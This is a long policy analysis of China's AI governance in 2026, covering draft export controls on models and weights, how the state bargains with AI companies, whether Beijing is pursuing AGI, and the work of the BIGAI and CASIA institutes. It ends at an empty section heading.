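| Foreign takeovers | Closer oversight | Registration before a foreign owner takes control |

The commerce ministry said in its answers to reporters (2026) that officials consulted the main companies before publishing. A lawyer who has represented Alibaba told The New York Times, in *Move Fast, but Obey the Rules*, that some influential technology companies had successfully lobbied to change earlier policies at the draft stage. But the July proposals were only options, and officials may never have intended to adopt the harshest ones. A May roundtable of Chinese legal experts had already suggested a tiered scheme, with a simple filing for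 basic open-source tools and a ban on releasing the most sensitive models. The October draft closely resembles that scheme, so the legal experts may have influenced it as much as the companies did.

### Selling access and handing over a model

Under the October draft, the test is whether restricted technology moves from China to another country. When a foreign customer uses a model through a website, an app or an API (a channel that lets one program send requests to another), the customer sends a question to the developer's servers and receives an answer, but the model's weights stay on those servers. The developer can refuse a customer, watch for misuse or switch the service off.

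Someone who holds the weights no longer needs the developer and can modify the model, as Stanford HAI explains in a brief on Chinese open models. Nobody can take the file back afterwards. The draft therefore treats the various ways of reaching foreign users differently:

- Online access is outside the controls, even if the model behind it is a restricted one. So are small versions that run on a user's own device, and technology that is already public.
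- Open release of weights is inside the controls but qualifies for an automatic licence, which the ministry describes as almost immediate. A company that installs a restricted model in its own cloud abroad may also qualify.
- Other installations of restricted models abroad need a licence from the state.
- Some exports would be illegal. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) lists models trained on the most sensitive national data, and agents that serve critical infrastructure, defence or core government work. The ban also covers AI that writes and mutates malicious code.

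The draft export controls would restrict a large model if its training took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, if it has more than 2 trillion parameters, or if it ranks in the global top ten, according to Stan (2026), *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use*. Models trained on what Chinese law calls "important data" would be restricted at any size. EconoTimes' *China Drafts Controls on 23 AI Technologies, Separates Service Access* (2026) notes that the draft does not name the rankings that count. This leaves officials plenty of room for judgement. Moonshot's Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, would exceed the size limit, but its weights were public before the draft appeared.

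The draft gives open release one of the easiest licences, even though publishing the weights hands the model to everyone at once, including foreign armies and criminals. A private contract with one foreign bank could face more paperwork. This is hard to explain if the only aim is to keep dangerous technology at home. The draft makes more sense as a compromise, in which Beijing protects a strategy that has won Chinese models users abroad and also learns in advance what is about to leave the country. Alfredo Montufar-Helu, a consultant in Beijing whom EconoTimes cites, sees a preference for keeping research and intellectual property in China while selling access abroad. His view fits the rules for closed models well but doesn't explain the easy treatment of open ones.

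It is still partly unclear what the rules cover. EconoTimes reports that researchers at major Chinese laboratories have asked whether they apply to training or running models on foreign companies' servers abroad. The draft promises easier licensing only for data centres that Chinese companies build and run themselves.

### The first registrations

Public comments on the draft catalogue closed on 15 November 2026, and the ministries do not appear to have published a final version by early December. One part has applied since 16 October. Until the new catalogue takes effect, a company must register before it transfers ownership of a listed technology abroad, licenses it for use abroad or passes control of it to a foreign owner. It must state the recipient, country, purpose and expected price. The duty also covers exports that were already under way. A founder who tried to repeat the Manus sale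 would now have to register it with the ministry first.

On 22 October Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to the state broadcaster CCTV, announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax, a Shanghai model developer, had registered. AsiaOne's *China's DeepSeek, MiniMax win approval for AI global use* (2026) called this state approval. In Chinese, 第一财经's *DeepSeek、MiniMax已完成开源和海外授权使用* (2026) says only that the two companies had completed the registration formalities, open release and overseas licensing. The ministry's notice describes a form to fill in and does not mention a decision on it. Officials could still contact a company after reading the form.

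DeepSeek's models were already available around the world before the registrations, as ChinaTechNews.com's *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026) points out. The registrations now give the commerce ministry notice of some models before foreign users hear about them. MiniMax's registration covers some models it has not yet released, according to 财联社's *DeepSeek、MiniMax完成AI模型出海登记 合规路径落地提振中国AI“出海”信心* (2026).

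Companies have kept publishing in the meantime. On 20 October, four days after the draft, DeepSeek released the software it uses to run its models. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November, although its ranking probably makes it a restricted model.

### What companies still choose for themselves

Chinese AI companies choose their own research aims. Liang kept DeepSeek working towards AGI while official plans emphasised applications, and no one is known to have ordered Moonshot to build Kimi K3.

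Moonshot also had business reasons for giving its weights away. Three days after it unveiled Kimi K3, it stopped taking new subscribers because demand had overwhelmed its computers. Kyle Chan of Brookings explains in Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* that publishing the weights lets other companies run the model on their own hardware, which spreads it further than Moonshot could on its own. American limits on chip sales make this more attractive, and Moonshot can still charge for its own service.

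The companies' open release of their models is only modest evidence of independence, because the state also favours it. In July, Xi called for "open source, collaboration and sharing" at the Shanghai conference. When companies do what the leadership praises, outsiders can't tell whether they are choosing freely or obeying.

Price competition is better evidence that AI companies don't always follow the state's wishes. In May 2024 a cheap DeepSeek model set off a price war in which Alibaba cut the price of one of its models by 97%. Since 2024 Chinese leaders have campaigned against "involution", their word for ruinous competition between companies, and in 2025 regulators summoned the food-delivery platforms over their price war. AI developers have continued to undercut each other, and in September 2026 DeepSeek cut prices again, by up to 60%. The state may tolerate this because low prices help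 to spread AI, which is the aim of AI Plus, but the developers do not seem to be obeying the campaign.

DeepSeek's experience is even stronger evidence. The company tried what officials wanted, found that it did not work, and returned to the Nvidia chips that officials were trying to replace.

### Ministries and local governments with different jobs

The Chinese state is made up of several bodies with different aims. China's securities regulator approved Ant's share sale about two weeks before other financial regulators helped stop it. DiDi's managers treated advice from the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) as optional, which makes more sense if no single office speaks for the government.

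Two ministries also treated open models differently in July 2026. *Global downloads of China's open-source AI models exceed 10 billion* (Global Times, 2026) reports that an industry ministry official announced on 20 July that global downloads of Chinese open models had passed 10 billion. The ministry counted this as a success in the same month that the commerce ministry was considering limits on such models. This doesn't prove that the two quarrelled, because the industry ministry's job is to promote the sector and the commerce ministry's is to control exports, and the October draft gave something to each.

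Local governments have their own interests. Cheap electricity in Gansu and Guizhou helped the central government's chip policy, and it also brought data centres to poor provinces. A city that has spent years attracting a start-up gains when the company wins foreign customers, so it has little reason to welcome a rule that slows the company down. No city has publicly opposed the export draft, and probably none would. Local officials can help a company more quietly, for example by arguing its case in Beijing.

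### Command, or bargaining within limits

One reading of these cases is that the state commands and companies obey, with some delay. MERICS writes of a "whole-of-nation" approach to developing large language models, and the cases of Ant, DiDi and Manus show what can happen to a company that misjudges what the state wants. Another reading is that the state sets limits and then bargains with companies over what they do within those limits.

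The bargaining view explains more of what has happened in AI since 2025 than the command view does. If the state simply gave orders, we would not expect cheaper power for companies that complained, permission to buy the H200, or an October draft so much milder than the July options. The companies have leverage because the state has not built a leading model without them and needs their engineers to catch up with the United States.

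But the bargain is very unequal. The state can change the limits after a company has acted, as it did when it undid Meta's purchase, and the company has no realistic chance of winning in court. Any single firm is also replaceable as long as several others are close behind, so companies have more influence as an industry than individually.

Public conflicts probably also understate the state's power. A founder of a start-up that sells to foreign businesses told 财联社 that, before the October draft, smaller companies had to guess where the limits were and held back much of their overseas business to be safe. Nobody ordered them to, and the plans they dropped don't appear in any list of disputes. A written rule may give these companies more freedom, even though it is a new control.

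## Is the Chinese state trying to build AGI?

The Chinese state officially supports looking for ways to build AGI, but it has not made AGI a national goal with a deadline and a budget. The five-year plan that China's legislature approved in March 2026 contains one clause on AGI. The heads of several Chinese AI companies talk about AGI much more openly, and commentators sometimes quote them as if they spoke for the government.

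Public debate is usually about a stronger claim, that China is racing the United States to AGI. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) defined a racing country as one that makes its decisions about advanced AI mainly to reach AGI before others do. They did not think such a race had begun. A government could fund AGI research for decades without racing, so evidence against a race doesn't prove that Beijing has no interest in AGI.

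### One Chinese term with two meanings

Much of the disagreement comes from translation. 人工智能 means "artificial intelligence", and 通用 means "general" or "for general use". The English term AGI implies human-level ability, while 通用 implies only breadth. A chatbot that translates contracts and fixes code is already 通用 compared with a face-recognition system, even if it does both badly.

Officials often use the word in this modest sense. Johnson reports that in June 2025 the industry ministry told its units to plan both "general large models" (通用大模型) and "industry-specific large models" (行业专用大模型). "General" here means that a model has many uses rather than one. But 通用人工智能 is also the usual Chinese translation of AGI, and the state-backed institute BIGAI uses it for agents with the core cognitive abilities of a human, so readers have to work out the meaning from context.

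### The 2017 plan and the "megaproject"

Johnson traces the goal of AGI back to the State Council's 2017 New Generation AI Development Plan, and translates one of its research topics as "data-driven general artificial intelligence mathematical models and theory". DigiChina's *China's 'New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan'* (2017) has "data-driven common AI data models and theories". The Chinese grammar allows both readings, because 通用 can modify either "artificial intelligence", which makes the topic models of general AI, or "models", which makes it general-purpose models for AI. DigiChina's version does contain a separate error, since the Chinese text that Johnson quotes has "mathematical models", not "data models".

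The phrase's position is stronger evidence against Johnson than its grammar is. It comes last among the topics in one of eight entries on basic theory, another of which covers quantum computing. The State Council set numerical targets for the size of the AI industry but none for this topic, which suggests that it was not a priority.

Johnson also cites the plan's aim of AI with "strong generalization capabilities". In machine learning, generalisation normally means that a model works on data it did not see in training. Even a spam filter has to do this, so the phrase is weak evidence that the plan was aiming for AGI. The passage on hybrid intelligence supports Johnson better. There, the drafters hoped for systems whose "learning and reflection approach or exceed human intelligence levels". They meant people and machines working together, but they were evidently already thinking about human-level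 ability in 2017.

In October 2018 Xi told a Politburo study session that scientists should "bravely venture into the uncharted zones" of AI. Johnson argues that the remark presupposed AGI, but accepts that Xi did not use the term. The remark would fit almost any ambitious research as well as it fits an AGI programme.

The "AI megaproject" of those years cost only $300 million, less than a twentieth of what DeepSeek raised from its first outside investors in 2026, and did not pay for a giant computing cluster. The sceptic in ChinaTalk's staged debate adds that Beijing's priorities at the time were face recognition, surveillance, self-driving cars and industrial automation.

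### What the Politburo meant in April 2023

A few months after ChatGPT appeared, the Politburo stressed the "development of artificial general intelligence" and the need for an "innovation ecosystem" around it. China's top leaders had never used the Chinese term, 通用人工智能, before. In ChinaTalk's debate between a believer and a sceptic, the believer argues that the leaders must have discussed human-level AI, because everyone else was discussing it that spring. The sceptic thinks they mostly had large language models in mind.

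To settle the question, the sceptic looks to party media, which usually explain what a big announcement meant. A couple of months after the meeting, an opinion article in the *People's Daily* referred to it directly and explained the difference between specialised AI and 通用人工智能. The writer used the second term for systems that can do many tasks, and described them as still in their "early stages". A technology in its early stages already exists in some form, so the description fits the chatbots of 2023 much better than a machine that can match people at most things.

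This article is the best single clue to what the Politburo meant, but it doesn't rule out a longer-term ambition. The leaders may have been thinking both of existing models and of what those models might become. Gao Wen, who heads Peng Cheng Laboratory and once briefed Xi on AI, gave the opposite view in the same newspaper in February 2025, when he described a "transitional phase from weak AI to strong AI". "Strong AI" is an older name for machines with human-like general intelligence, so at least one scientist with access to the leadership was saying that this was where AI was heading.

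The industry ministry responded to the Politburo by including 通用人工智能 in a new round of project funding, alongside humanoid robots, brain-computer interfaces and the metaverse. The AGI projects were supposed to set up data centres with 1,024 graphics chips by 2025, about 1% the size of the 100,000-chip clusters that American companies were building. Officials would probably have asked for more chips if they had believed the Politburo had told them to build a human-level machine.

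### Cities and provinces

The city of Beijing went further than the national government. In May 2023 it published measures for promoting 通用人工智能, which included pooling computing power from several cloud providers, creating open training data and "exploring new paths toward AGI" (探索通用人工智能新路径). The new paths were embodied AI, which learns by acting through a body such as a robot, and systems modelled on the brain. The document uses 通用人工智能 in both senses. The stronger meaning fits the search for new paths, because the city would not need to look for paths to something that already existed. But the city also planned to apply 通用人工智能 to medicine, finance and self-driving cars, and there the term must mean models that existed or soon would.

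Elsewhere the term often meant little more than "large models". In December 2023 the city of Ulanqab, in Inner Mongolia, hosted a "General Artificial Intelligence Innovation Application Competition" with more than 120 companies. Anhui province helped to run a similar contest for over 300 teams, and some winners could get large subsidies if they moved their projects to the province. Johnson counts these events as steps in AGI's rise to a policy goal, but they are better understood as ordinary competition for business, because human-level AI does not yet exist to be applied.

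Shanghai's April 2025 notice looks more like a research agenda. It divided 通用人工智能 into embodied, scientific, spatial, group and brain-inspired intelligence. Together with the 2023 measures in Beijing, it is good evidence that two rich cities wanted to support AGI research.

### From Xi's 2025 session to the five-year plan

Xi returned to AI at a Politburo study session in April 2025, three months after DeepSeek's R1 model made headlines around the world. He told his colleagues to "seize the decisive opportunity and win the advantage" (占领先机、赢得优势). Johnson calls this a tacit endorsement of AGI.

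The official summary is clearer evidence of a broader ambition than of an aim to build AGI. In the passages Johnson quotes, Xi wanted better basic theory, Chinese hardware and software that foreigners could not cut off, and an innovation system "led by enterprises". He spoke of "new-generation AI", not 通用人工智能 (artificial general intelligence). Johnson replies that "new-generation AI" has included general intelligence since 2017, but that reply depends on the disputed phrase in the 2017 plan.

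The March 2026 plan is much stronger evidence. After a list of technologies to encourage, including AI agents, embodied AI and swarm intelligence, it adds the phrase 探索通用人工智能发展路径, or "explore development paths for AGI". Trivium China's *15th Five-Year Plan puts AI at center of digital economy agenda* (2026) describes the plan as the first consequential national policy document to mention AGI, which implies that Trivium doesn't accept Johnson's translation of the 2017 phrase.

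The clause closely resembles the one in the city of Beijing's measures, so nearly the same wording moved from a municipal policy to the country's main planning document in under three years. In both versions, officials still have to explore a path to the technology, which suggests that it doesn't exist yet. The term could still be translated as "general-purpose AI", but that reading is harder to defend here than in 2023, when large models were new, because by 2026 China already had plenty of general-purpose models and didn't need to look for a path to them.

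On the other hand, the clause on AGI takes up less than half a sentence in a 140-page document, as a participant in the online discussion *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan* pointed out. The document mentions AI as a whole more than fifty times, according to American Affairs' *National Orchestration and Provincial Competition* (2026).

The verbs are more informative than the length. The planners want to "fully implement" AI Plus, "accelerate breakthroughs" in AI theory and core technologies, and "seize the commanding heights" of industrial applications. They only want to "explore" AGI. That instruction sets no target, so an official can satisfy it by funding a few research groups.

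ChinaTalk's sceptic interpreted the 2023 meeting by looking at what officials and party media said next. The same method works for the 2026 plan, and it gives a similar result:

- On 7 July, Wang Ruomeng of the planning agency NDRC set out five lines of AI work for the years to 2030. As 第一财经 reports them, they are homegrown innovation, practical use, cooperation across the industry, international openness, and safety. AGI is not on the list. Wang did promise more basic research, and wanted AI to take over dangerous, dirty and exhausting jobs first.
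- In late July, seven government departments invited bids for 24 research tasks in six areas. AI is one area, and consumer goods is another, according to Ma (2026), in *China launches innovation task program targeting AI, robotics and key tech*.
- On 26 August, the industry ministry promised to let practical uses lead the development of AI. Xinhua's *强基础、拓应用，人工智能如何打开发展新空间* (2026) sums up the aim as a move from "technical breakthrough" to "value creation". The ministry also plans to support advanced training chips, brain-inspired intelligence and world models, which are AI systems that predict how their surroundings will change.
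- In September, the Chinese Academy of Sciences launched a programme for frontier science whose first ten projects cover subjects such as dark matter and synthetic cells. The science ministry listed AI among its own priorities on the same day, along with quantum technology, chips and the deep sea, as Ma (2026) describes in *China steps up frontier science push with new program*.

Many researchers regard brain-inspired systems and world models as possible routes to AGI. The industry ministry is therefore doing some of the exploration the plan asks for, but as part of a programme meant mainly to get AI into factories.

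### Xi's speech in Shanghai

On 17 July 2026 Xi spoke in person at the World AI Conference for the first time. In the official English text, *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony* (2026), he asks "How to get along with thinking machines?" and makes four recommendations, on openness, safety, respect for different cultures, and global governance. He says AI should be "a trusted tool for humanity" and remain "always under human control". He does not mention AGI in the recommendations or in his account of China's own plans.

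When Xi described China's progress, he talked about industry. He valued the country's core "smart economy" industries at 1 trillion yuan or more, about the 2017 plan's 2030 target for AI's core industry, though the two categories may not match. He also mentioned smart devices in homes and intelligent manufacturing. If he saw AGI as the main goal, he might have mentioned how close Chinese laboratories were to it, especially since Moonshot had unveiled Kimi K3 that same week.

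The speech also offers some evidence for the other side of the argument. In DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference* (2026), Rebecca Arcesati of MERICS notes that Xi referred to "loss of control" (失控), his first known mention of that risk specifically for AI. He also distinguished risks inherent in the technology from secondary ones. ChinaTalk's believer argued in 2025 that people who don't believe in transformative AI have no reason to fear a catastrophe from it. If Xi is really worried that AI could escape control, he presumably thinks very capable AI is possible.

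But Chinese leaders could believe AGI is possible without trying to build it, and it is uncertain whether they are really worried about it. Arcesati doubts that they share the concerns of international AI safety researchers, and points out that "control" in Chinese policy can mean political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group thinks Beijing talks about safety more now because Chinese models are approaching the frontier and because it wants credibility abroad.

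Xi was addressing foreigners as well as officials, so the speech is a poor guide to anything Beijing would prefer to hide. Zheng (2026), in *China narrows AI gap, challenges US influence*, describes "open source" and "inclusive AI" as the themes China is using to promote its vision of global governance. Jordan Schneider, in ChinaTalk's *Kimi and Xi* (2026), compares the speech to Xi's defence of open trade at Davos in 2017, which China followed within weeks with economic pressure on South Korea. But his colleague Irene Zhang finds the speech's themes consistent with official documents since about 2022, so the foreign audience can't fully explain them.

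### How well the two cases hold up

Johnson's best argument, which doesn't depend on any translation, is that Beijing wants both frontier research and widespread use, and expects each to help the other. Officials who talk constantly about factories and hospitals may therefore still want AGI. This is a fair reply to anyone who treats AI Plus as proof that Beijing has no interest in AGI. But it makes the theory hard to disprove, because speeches about applications then count as evidence that Beijing wants AGI just as much as speeches about the frontier do.

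Hannas and colleagues at CSET give a different reason to take the state's interest in AGI seriously. In two 2025 reports, which American Affairs draws on, they describe Chinese researchers who doubt that larger language models will lead to AGI, and others who expect it to come from machines that learn in the physical world. If officials agree with these researchers, the lack of a giant Chinese computing cluster is weaker evidence against a state AGI programme than ChinaTalk's sceptic thinks. The five-year plan mentions embodied AI and AGI in the same sentence, which is consistent with officials sharing these researchers' views.

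China's government would want robots even if it had no interest in AGI, because the country has a huge manufacturing sector and an ageing population. Its funding for embodied AI therefore can't show whether officials are hoping for general intelligence or for machines that can do manual work.

Sceptics rely more on what the state has not done. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke, writing in The Wire China in 2025, found no sign of a Chinese equivalent to the Manhattan Project, the American wartime effort to build the atomic bomb. They reported that most of the influential policy advisers saw today's AI as a promising step towards AGI but probably not enough to reach it. The leadership had not made AGI a national priority or target, and it was unclear whether leaders even wanted AGI. Since then, AGI has entered the five-year plan, but without a target.

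Ding Xuexiang, who chairs the science commission, would probably play a large part in any national AGI programme. He has said that China "will not blindly follow trends or engage in unrestrained international competition". ChinaTalk's believer dismisses this as diplomacy meant to avoid alarming Washington. That is possible, but the ministries' spending is consistent with what Ding said.

Kyle Chan at Brookings argues that Chinese companies compete on efficiency, adoption and physical products instead of AGI. The evidence on adoption and products is useful, but efficiency is a weak indicator of a company's goals. Chan explains that American export controls leave Chinese laboratories short of chips, and a laboratory without enough chips has to be efficient whether or not it wants AGI.

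On the documents alone, the sceptics have the better case about priorities, and Johnson is right about where policy is heading. Official use of the term has moved from a city to the national plan, and from a vague phrase to a path that officials should explore. American Affairs describes the central government as "not yet having decided on any single approach", which is probably the most accurate summary. The government supports several approaches and can put more money into one of them later.

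### The founders

Chinese company leaders have been much less cautious than officials. Most of the following statements appear in ChinaTalk's debate from early 2025, and Johnson quotes Wu's statement from September of that year.

| Speaker | On AGI |
|---|---|
| Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek | "Our destination is AGI" |
| Yang Zhilin, Moonshot AI | "the only meaningful thing to do in the next 10 years" |
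| Tang Jie, Z.ai | wants to plan for AGI based on large models and "lead the world" |
| Yan Junjie, MiniMax | compares the road to AGI to the Long March |
| Eddie Wu, Alibaba | AGI is a certainty, and the ultimate goal is artificial superintelligence |
| Robin Li, Baidu | today's most powerful AI is "far from AGI" |

Johnson treats Wu's statement, along with the launch of R1, as a sign that the party-state now considers general intelligence "both attainable and necessary". That is a lot to infer from one chief executive's words, especially as Wu had already given a commercial reason for Alibaba's goal that would apply whatever the Politburo thought. He argued that about half of the world's GDP goes to wages, so a machine that could do most human work would create the largest industry in the world.

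Founders also have an incentive to talk about AGI, whatever their actual plans, because it helps them attract investors and young researchers. Liang's words deserve more weight than most because he repeated them privately to investors in 2026, when he could have promised quick profits instead.

In January 2026 several leading developers met at the AGI-Next summit, which a Tsinghua University laboratory organised. Geopolitechs' *A Coversation between China's Big Four in Foundation Models* (2026) records their discussion. Lin Junyang, who led the development of Alibaba's Qwen models, said that Chinese laboratories used most of their computing power to deliver existing products, while OpenAI had plenty left for exploring new ideas. He described the appeal of AGI in practical terms, as solving rare problems that people can't find help with anywhere else. Tang warned that the gap with American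 models might not have narrowed.

Tang also said he wanted the government to improve the business environment, reduce pressure on start-ups, and make competition between large and small firms fairer. None of this would require a national AGI project, and a founder in any other industry might ask for roughly the same things.

The state is willing to claim the results. Four weeks after Xi's speech, *China advances global AI governance on all fronts* (Chen and Gu, 2026), an article in the state newspaper Global Times, presented Moonshot's Kimi K3 as a member of the "China team". Praise after the fact doesn't make Moonshot's goal a state goal, but it suggests that Beijing sees nothing wrong with a private company pursuing it.

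### What the strong models of 2026 changed

Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and Moonshot's Kimi K3 reopened the debate in the summer of 2026. An article in The Wire China that year argued that the models had shocked people who misread Beijing's focus on deployment as a sign that China was "not AGI-pilled", or not convinced that AGI is coming. The models do show that Chinese laboratories had not lost interest in the frontier. Some of the sceptics' evidence about investors is also out of date. In early 2025 sceptics could say that no major Chinese AI start-up, except possibly DeepSeek, was worth more than $3.3 billion, but by June 2026 DeepSeek was worth more than $50 billion.

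None of this is direct evidence of what the state wants. Private companies built both models, and the ministries put practical uses first in their July and August 2026 plans even though officials knew how good the models were. The change is mostly in what Chinese laboratories can do. If Beijing did decide to pursue AGI, it could now start with several laboratories that are a few months behind the American leaders.

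The state's intent could still change as AI improves. The advisers whom Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke described doubted that the current approach could reach AGI, and every large improvement in language models gives them a reason to reconsider. According to American Affairs, there are already new reasons to believe that party officials take superintelligence seriously. If they do, this has not yet led to a budget or deadline that outsiders can see.

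### AI as a normal technology

Schneider and his colleagues think that Chinese leaders see AI as a "normal technology". On this view, AI can transform an economy, as electricity and the internet did, but it does so gradually, and most of the benefit goes to those who find good uses for it. There is no single moment after which the leader has won. American Affairs finds a similar view in *AI Superpowers*, a 2018 book by the investor Kai-Fu Lee, and considers that view perhaps the most influential in Chinese policy.

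This theory explains several choices that would be strange if China were racing to build AGI. As Aqib Zakaria of ChinaTalk observes, Americans tend to see a conflict between making AI open and making it safe, but Beijing treats AI like the internet, which can spread everywhere as long as cybersecurity is good. The theory also explains why the state discourages companies from buying Nvidia's chips. If Beijing expected AGI within a few years, it would want the best chips immediately, but if it expects decades of gradual progress, it can accept weaker models for a while to build up its own chip industry.

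Xi himself has put AI in the same category as electric cars. In July 2025, worried about waste, he asked whether every province really had to develop AI, computing power and new energy vehicles.

Two decisions in 2026 fit the theory less well: the permission to buy Nvidia's H200 and the October draft of export controls on the most powerful Chinese models. Neither is strong evidence against it. The permission came with conditions, and the draft would grant automatic licences for most open models, which would be odd if the state believed the technology could decide which country dominates the world.

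The evidence would be stronger if Beijing sacrificed something it values. It could move scarce chips from competing companies into one cluster, or let laboratories buy all the Nvidia chips they could get and accept the damage to Huawei. It could keep the best models for the government and forbid companies from releasing them openly, losing foreign users whom China has worked hard to win. A ministry could also replace "explore" with a dated target, as the State Council has done for AI Plus. ChinaTalk's debate ended with a similar test: a radical centralisation of resources and a change in public tone.

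A secret programme might avoid the change of tone but would struggle to hide the other signs. It would need tens of thousands of advanced chips and many of the few hundred people who know how to train the best models. Chip suppliers and the researchers' employers would notice when they disappeared.

The leadership could also change its mind quickly. Schneider thinks a Chinese model with hacking abilities like those of Anthropic's Mythos might frighten Beijing into a different policy, as he believes Mythos did Washington. Xi left himself room for this in Shanghai, where he closed with the line "a man of wisdom adapts to changes", from a debate of 81 BC about whether the Han dynasty should keep its state monopolies on salt and iron.

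## What are the state-backed AGI institutes building?

The closest thing China has to a state AGI programme is the work of two state-funded research groups that both use Wuhan as a test site. The Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence (BIGAI) wants to build an AI that learns as a child does, and a sister institute in Wuhan is simulating a city district. The Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences (CASIA) develops Zidong Taichu, a large model that handles text, images and sound. Both groups have published research and given demonstrations, but there is no public evidence that either has a system as capable as the models of DeepSeek, Moonshot or Alibaba.

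### BIGAI and the Institute of Automation

According to Johnson, BIGAI opened in 2020 with backing from the Beijing city government and the science and education ministries, in partnership with Peking and Tsinghua universities. Its director, Zhu Songchun, is a computer vision expert who ran a laboratory at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) for 18 years, partly funded by US Defense Department grants.

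CSET's *Summary of Spotlight on Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence* describes BIGAI as the only Chinese laboratory that openly made AGI its sole mission. In statements to state bodies, Zhu has compared the project to "two bombs, one satellite", the Mao-era programme that gave China nuclear weapons, missiles and its first satellite. BIGAI does have a single goal and state money, and it has hosted a national key laboratory for general AI since October 2022. But the comparison is generous, because BIGAI has no public deadline and no known authority over other organisations' researchers or computers, whereas Mao's government could assign scientists and factories from across the country to its project.

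Beijing's institutes disagree on method. CSET found that BIGAI chose not to build very large language models. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) prefers the approach BIGAI rejected. In February 2026 *Nature* published BAAI's paper on handling several kinds of media by predicting the next item in a sequence, as language models do with text. BAAI's chairman, Huang Tiejun, believes the path to AGI has been found, according to Geopolitechs' *BAAI Chairman Huang Tiejun*. A central programme could also fund rival methods, but someone would then have to compare the results and move money to the better one, and no organisation is known to do that for these institutes.

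CASIA's model, Zidong Taichu, has a more practical purpose. Wang Jinqiao's team launched it in 2021 as the world's first multimodal model with 100 billion parameters. According to the Chinese Academy of Sciences' *Chinese Researcher on Multimodal Model* (2026), a centre at CASIA now does the theory, an institute called Wuhan AI Research does the engineering, and a company chaired by Wang sells the products. Zidong Taichu's stated aim in 2022 was AGI, but by June 2026 Wang was describing the team's "core mission" as getting the technology into industry and raising productivity, which is very close to the aim of AI Plus.

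### Small data, big tasks

BIGAI's technical idea took shape at UCLA. In *Dark, Beyond Deep* (Zhu, Gao et al., 2020), Yixin Zhu and colleagues, including Zhu Songchun, criticised what they called "big data for small tasks", in which researchers train a system on a huge number of labelled pictures to do one narrow job. They proposed "small data for big tasks", in which a single system learns to do many things from few examples.

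They argued that people can do this because they have common sense about things a picture doesn't show. Someone who looks at a photograph of a kitchen knows that water is about to come out of the kettle, and that a person stood the ketchup bottle on its head so that gravity would move the ketchup towards the opening. If a dog seems to float in the air, the viewer knows there must be a glass table under it. They listed five kinds of hidden knowledge: what objects are for, how physics works, what people intend, what causes what, and what people want.

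BIGAI later turned this into a description of what an AGI should be. Peng, Han and colleagues (2024), in *The Tong Test*, set out the design together with a way of testing it ("tong" is the first syllable of the Chinese word for "general"). In simplified form, the agent works like this:

1. Its designers give it values, which are preferences that hold across tasks, such as preferring a tidy room to a messy one. There are five levels of values, from survival to the good of the group.
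2. The agent compares the world with its values and sets itself a task, without waiting for an instruction.
3. It uses its knowledge of cause and effect to work out which actions could succeed.
4. It acts, observes the result and learns from it.

Their example is a hungry monkey. Hunger is the value, and it produces the task of getting bananas. The monkey is physically unable to jump the two metres to reach them, so it climbs the tree instead.

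The paper also defines a task mathematically, as a pair of sets of situations:

T = (ϕ_initial, ϕ_target), where ϕ = {s | f_i(s) = t_i, i = 1, …, k}

Here *s* is a complete state of the environment, each f_i measures one feature of it, and t_i is the value that feature must have. If the task is to clear a table, ϕ_target contains every state with no objects on the table, regardless of where the objects were moved. A simulator can create unlimited tasks by changing the starting and target conditions, and can automatically check whether the agent succeeded.

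In December 2025, Sun, Wu and colleagues released *TongSIM*, a free virtual world where agents can practise and learn by acting. Built with the video-game software Unreal Engine, it has 115 indoor scenes, from modern flats to medieval castles, and a connected town with schools, hospitals and traffic. A researcher controls the agent's body through a program, and the simulator returns what the agent would see and the state of nearby objects. Mistakes have no real-world consequences, and many copies of the agent can train at the same time.

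### How this differs from a language model

BIGAI's agent is meant to derive its tasks from its own values and get most of its knowledge from experience. A language model, by contrast, learns mainly by predicting the next fragment of text across an enormous collection of writing. Further training teaches it to follow instructions, and users supply its tasks.

Peng and colleagues argued that models such as GPT-4 fell short of AGI because they had no purposes of their own, reasoned poorly about causes and were connected to the world only through language. They wrote that a household AGI should respond to a crying baby even if nobody had trained it for that situation.

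The argument has held up best for robots, since text contains little information about how hard to grip a cup. It has held up least well on generality, because the 2020 paper offered a choice between big data for small tasks and small data for big ones, whereas language models use a huge amount of data for a huge range of tasks. They can now also process images and complete long jobs with software tools. BIGAI itself uses language models, alongside fixed rules, to control the background characters in TongSIM.

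BIGAI also makes a weaker argument. Peng and colleagues reason that if being able to do 100 tasks doesn't make a system general, being able to do 101 won't either, so an AGI must be able to do infinitely many. The same reasoning would imply that no number of grains of sand makes a heap. A system can become general gradually, without any single task making the difference.

The built-in values have also attracted political criticism. In *Wuhan's AI Development*, Hannas, Chang and Chou (2025) expect them to include the Communist Party's priorities, so that what the AI learns and produces suits the Party. The Tong Test paper takes its values from psychologists such as Abraham Maslow and calls for separate systems to restrain the agent. The AI could end up with both kinds of values, since the owner of a design with an explicit list can easily add to it. But the owner of a language model can also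 shape its values through training, so this danger is not specific to BIGAI's approach.

### What the two groups built in Wuhan

In May 2021, CASIA announced a "General Artificial Intelligence Platform" in Wuhan with Huawei and the East Lake High-tech Development Zone, a district better known as Optics Valley. Zidong Taichu runs on Huawei's chips and software in a new computing centre in the district. Zhu's group followed in November 2022 with the PKU-Wuhan Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a branch of Peking University's AI work, where Zhu is chief scientist.

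The computing centre started with 100 petaflops (a petaflop is a thousand trillion operations per second) and had 400 by September 2024. One Nvidia H100 chip provides about 1 petaflop at the precision AI centres usually quote, so the centre had the equivalent of roughly 400 H100s, a tiny fraction of a large American cluster. Wuhan as a whole expected to have 30,000 petaflops in 2025, but spread over several centres that also serve universities, telecoms customers and scientific research.

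The centre reported 270 users in March 2023 and 300 companies in September 2024. If the two figures count the same thing, growth was slow. The figures don't show whether a client used the centre every day or only signed an agreement.

### The social simulator

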